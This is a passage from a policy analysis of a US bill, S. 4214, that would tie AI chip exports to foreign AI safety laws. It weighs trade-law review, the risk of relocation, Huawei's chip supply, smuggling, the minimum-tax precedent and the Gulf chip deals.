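Each country would need a way to apply, a preliminary decision with written reasons, a chance to respond, and a review by someone other than the officials who refused it. The EU's Court of Justice independently reviewed adequacy decisions in the *Schrems* cases, but American law exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review. S. 4214 borrows only definitions from the main export control statute, so it is unclear whether that exemption would apply. The bill should name a court or tribunal to review refusals.

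The timing in S. 4214 is a more serious defect. The Appellate Body criticised the United States for giving some countries three years to adapt and others about four months, and S. 4214 would give them none. The government should first offer to negotiate with every country that buys the hardware, then give them all the same amount of time to legislate. It would not have to reach an agreement with any of them.

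The United States would also need to show that it accepted similar limits at home. The bill's moratorium would help, but American companies could keep releasing unapproved models from their existing data centres. This is another reason for Congress to pass its own approval law first.

The judges in the shrimp cases objected to banning safely caught shrimp just because the boat's government had failed the test. By the same logic, the Commerce Department should also let companies in Belmark buy chips if they accept equivalent tests and inspections, even if Belmark has no law requiring them. This change would weaken the bill's leverage, but the department could preserve some of it by requiring outside inspectors and an annual renewal for each company. A national law would then still be cheaper for a country with many data centres.

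## Evidence on whether standards fall under competition

A conditional exemption could satisfy a trade court and still lower AI safety standards. AI companies might move to countries that refuse the rules, or rival suppliers might sell those countries the chips they need. The country offering exemptions might also grant them in return for something other than safety, such as investment or military help. The evidence is strongest for this last risk, because the United States already grants such exemptions for AI chips.

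### Whether AI companies would move

Economists have long asked whether strict environmental rules drive factories to "pollution havens", countries with weaker rules. In 2010 Rema Hanna found that American multinationals facing tighter air pollution rules at home increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by 9%. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that such rules move some production in the most polluting industries, but the effect is small compared with general trends in production. Most factories have stronger reasons to stay near their customers, workers and suppliers.

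Companies can move profits much more easily than factories. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2022 that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens. Governments have responded by undercutting one another's tax rates, and the average corporate rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018.

AI resembles both cases. A data centre is tied to its land and power supply, like a factory, but a developer on another continent can rent it and copy a finished model abroad within hours. Rules on data centres should therefore cause less relocation than rules on the developers who use them.

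AI safety laws are too new for a study of this kind, but chips, power and money seem to influence where data centres go more than regulation does. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, lists capital, available energy and "regulatory flexibility" as the advantages of the undemocratic countries that want to build very large data centres. The regulatory obstacles it describes in the United States concern permits and energy, not model testing.

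A 500-megawatt data centre in Belmark that paid two cents less per kilowatt-hour than one in Arden would save about $88 million a year, probably far more than a safety audit would cost. Approval before release is the most likely exception, because delaying a leading model by two months could cost its developer more than the cheaper power would save.

Stopping construction altogether has a clearer effect. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, mainly because of their power use, and many developers built in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor instead, partly because land and power were also cheaper there. The moratorium in S. 4214 could similarly push American construction abroad, to whichever countries qualified for the chips.

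Developers have a harder time escaping safety rules by moving abroad if the rules cover every model sold in a market, wherever its developer is based, as the EU's do. An exemption scheme adds another obstacle, because a developer that moves to a country outside the scheme loses its supply of new chips. Relocation is therefore a serious danger only if that country can get chips from a rival, a smuggler or a government that gives exemptions too freely.

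### How many chips China can supply

China is the only likely alternative source of large numbers of advanced AI chips, and Huawei is its leading chip designer. The research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's expected output in 2026 with Nvidia's, measuring both in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) that would provide the same computing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
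|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one chip (Ascend 950 and B300) | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth (Ascend 950DT and B300) | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Approximate price (Ascend 950DT and B300) | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated 4%, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, and projected a fall to 2% in 2027. However, Epoch AI calculates that the two companies' chips may offer equal value for money on work limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, which includes much of the work of running a finished model.

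Huawei's main bottleneck is fast memory. Its leading chip last year used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and processors made by TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, after which its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied on Chinese memory alone. Manufacturing is also slow. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

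Few of these chips seem likely to leave China soon. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) noted in December that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and could not meet demand at home. By September 2026, Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027.

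A rival can weaken a threat against a small country without matching Nvidia. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output would be 88,000 H100 equivalents, more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years. If China chose to spare that many for political reasons, a country the size of Belmark could refuse Arden's terms. The Emirates could not, because Huawei makes too few chips to meet their demand. Their 2025 agreement with the United States envisaged 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At the average computing power of the chips Nvidia is making in 2026, that is nearly 2 million H100 equivalents, more than twice Huawei's entire output. In the adoption formula, s is therefore high for a small buyer that China wants as a friend and low for a very large one.

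### Smuggled and rented chips

So far, evasion has given China almost as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

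Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. AI Frontiers describes ByteDance and Alibaba using large numbers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total AI computing power at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's, mostly from domestic chips and chips rented through the cloud. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Counting the chips a country owns can therefore badly understate the computing power its developers can use.

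This is the best evidence that AI work moves in response to regulation. But the restriction was a ban on hardware, and the companies moved their computing to where they could get the hardware. A developer that wanted to avoid safety tests would instead have to leave the countries with the best hardware supply.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in foreign data centres (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100 chips to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

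The same rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Malaysian AI safety law would not by itself restore Malaysian companies' access, so the rule pressures these countries to prevent smuggling but gives them no reason to regulate AI developers.

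An exemption scheme could use the same controls to stop developers in Corland from renting chips in Belmark. But cloud companies would have to check many more customers, because S. 4214 would restrict nearly every country at first. They would also lose money each time they turned a customer away.

### Models that anyone can download

A country can also use advanced AI without training its own. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and adapt them. The best of these models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that smaller versions run on ordinary servers, which makes them one of the few ways for poorer countries to have independent AI.

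Open-weight models reduce the value of chips to a country that wants AI mainly for schools, offices and public services. They reduce it much less if the country wants to train a leading model itself, or if millions of people want to use a large model, since each answer takes computing power. A chip ban therefore remains mostly effective against governments with ambitions in AI, whose laws also matter most for safety.

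Downloadable models can also undermine the rules after a country adopts them. If Belmark requires its developers to test their models but lets companies download untested ones from abroad, the law covers only a small part of the AI used there. Gomes cites research in which testers removed a model's safeguards in minutes, using a few dozen training examples. The equivalence test would therefore have to cover companies that modify or deploy a model as well as those that train one.

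Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand to smugglers, offshore providers and private copies that nobody monitors. The smuggling figures support the first part. They don't show that the restrictions made the world less safe, because Chinese developers could have bought many more chips legally without the restrictions. But the argument is a good reason for Arden to offer supervised cloud access to companies in countries that have not yet qualified.

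### Whether refusing to sell builds up a rival

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that refusing to sell chips to China encouraged it to develop its own. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) summarises the view that it is better to keep some American leverage by having Chinese AI run on American chips than to leave the market to Huawei. Sacks also warned that China would export Huawei chips together with Chinese models to poorer countries. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) gives this view some support. It found that Chinese chip production had sped up while the American controls were in force, and that the chip shortage had probably encouraged Chinese developers to make their models more efficient.

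The main reply, from CFR, Epoch AI and AI Frontiers, is that Huawei can't yet make enough chips for this to matter. It already can't fill its orders, so extra customers would help it little. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produces in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

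China's behaviour since the United States relaxed its controls also counts against Sacks. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy it. When Washington approved the far more powerful H200 that December, Beijing told them to pause their orders, and it later reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that its share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. The Chinese government appears determined to build up domestic chip suppliers whether or not the United States sells to China. Some analysts cited by Khawam instead saw the hesitation as a bargaining tactic. Either way, a promise of chips would have less influence over Chinese AI law than China's chip shortage suggests.

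The reply is more convincing for the next three years than for the 2030s. China's memory shortage should ease as its factories expand, and Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its chips from 2030 to make up for its older manufacturing process. A worldwide ban would also push more buyers towards alternatives. CNAS reports that even close allies have already called for computing power that does not depend on the United States.

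### The exemption from the global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a country taxes them less, it can collect the difference. Otherwise the company's home country can collect it, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. A government that doesn't join therefore loses the revenue to other governments, much as a country without a carbon price does under the EU's carbon border levy.

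The threat worked on several tax havens. Bermuda, which had no general corporate income tax, began taxing the income of large multinationals at 15% in 2025. The United Arab Emirates introduced a 15% top-up tax the same year.

The United States did not adopt the agreed rules. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill whose section 899 would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. The other G7 governments agreed in June to exempt groups with American parent companies from the home-country and third-country charges, and Congress dropped section 899. More than 140 countries and territories accepted the exemption in January 2026.

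The published conditions for the exemption are general, and other countries can apply, but only the United States qualified at the start. It has had its own minimum tax on foreign profits since 2017, so the other governments could argue that they were recognising an equivalent system. But the American tax is weaker because it combines profits from different countries. A company that earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5% and $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25% pays an average rate of 15%, so it owes the United States nothing more. Under the global rules it would owe another $10 million on its profits in the haven.

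American companies still have to pay any top-up tax that a haven itself charges, which preserves part of the original rule. But havens now have less reason to charge them the tax, since other foreign governments have agreed not to collect what a haven leaves untaxed.

An AI scheme would face the same pressure from any target country that could retaliate. China has already used such pressure against American export controls. In November 2025 the United States began a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. This was part of a deal in which China suspended new limits on rare earth exports.

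### What the United States asked of the Gulf states

The United States had more leverage over the Gulf states, which wanted American chips and had few alternatives, and it used that leverage successfully before 2025. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese hardware, and its investment fund sold its shares in Chinese companies, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. So access to American technology can change how a foreign company behaves, at least when the American government cares about the change.

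In May 2025 the Trump administration announced agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. CNAS describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment involving Saudi Arabia, with the security measures still to be worked out. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to align their national security rules with American ones to prevent chips from being diverted. That November the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

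The Emirates received a much broader exemption in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, can receive advanced AI chips in the country without a licence. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Department must decide within 30 days based on national security and foreign policy, including how well the company complies with export rules.

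The official reasons for the change include the Emirates' help against Iran, their controls on sensitive exports, and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, adds that the change creates revenue for American technology companies. The terms don't require the Emirates to have an AI safety law or G42 to test its models.

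The relationship did include some safety measures. Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement in 2024 that covered responsible development as well as security, and G42 joined voluntary international commitments on frontier AI safety that year. Secure data centres also make it harder to steal a dangerous model. But these commitments apply to companies, and the United States did not require a public regulator that could enforce them as a condition of its 2026 exemption.

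The United States set similar terms for selling H200 chips to China. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register capped shipments at half of the chip's American sales and required buyers to screen their customers. Khawam also reports a 25% tariff for the US Treasury and estimates that the cap would have allowed nearly 900,000 chips, about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. Washington asked for money and security checks in return for these valuable chips, but did not ask China to require its developers to test their models.

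In these cases the American government chose not to ask for safety rules, rather than asking and then giving way. The cases therefore can't show how the Emirates would have responded to a demand for an AI safety law, though they do show what competes with safety when a government decides who gets chips. Each such deal also weakens a later scheme, because the Emirates now have by right much of what the scheme would offer as a reward.

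A scheme written into law would be harder to trade away than an export rule. Congress could forbid exemptions for countries that failed the equivalence test, or require a public explanation and a vote for each exemption. The tax agreement suggests that a law might not be enough, because many governments had passed the minimum tax into law before they agreed to the American exemption.

### When competition raises standards

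Competition for access to a market can also lead countries to adopt stricter standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in 1995, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. German carmakers that had already met those limits to sell in California supported stricter rules in Europe, where some of their rivals had not yet invested in cleaner cars.

Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash found a similar pattern in labour law. Among 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, those exporting to countries with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. The link was weaker for how governments treated workers in practice. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati, who studied 135 countries over a similar period, found that governments tended to lower labour standards when others did, and competed more by weakening enforcement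 than by weakening the law. The two studies suggest that market access can strengthen labour laws even as competition for business weakens their enforcement.

In these cases, standards rose when the rule was closely tied to something the exporter or government wanted. A car that failed the exhaust test could not be sold in California, and a haven that kept its tax rate low would lose the revenue to another country. AI chips could be used in a similar way, since Gulf companies compete with one another for American approval.

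In AI, no supplier makes safety rules a condition of that approval. The United States could do so when licence-free access for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. Under the current rule, they can keep this access by becoming American companies or by applying again. The Commerce Department could ask them at that point for independent tests of their most capable models. G42's response would be the first direct evidence of whether offering access to chips can lead companies to adopt AI safety measures.
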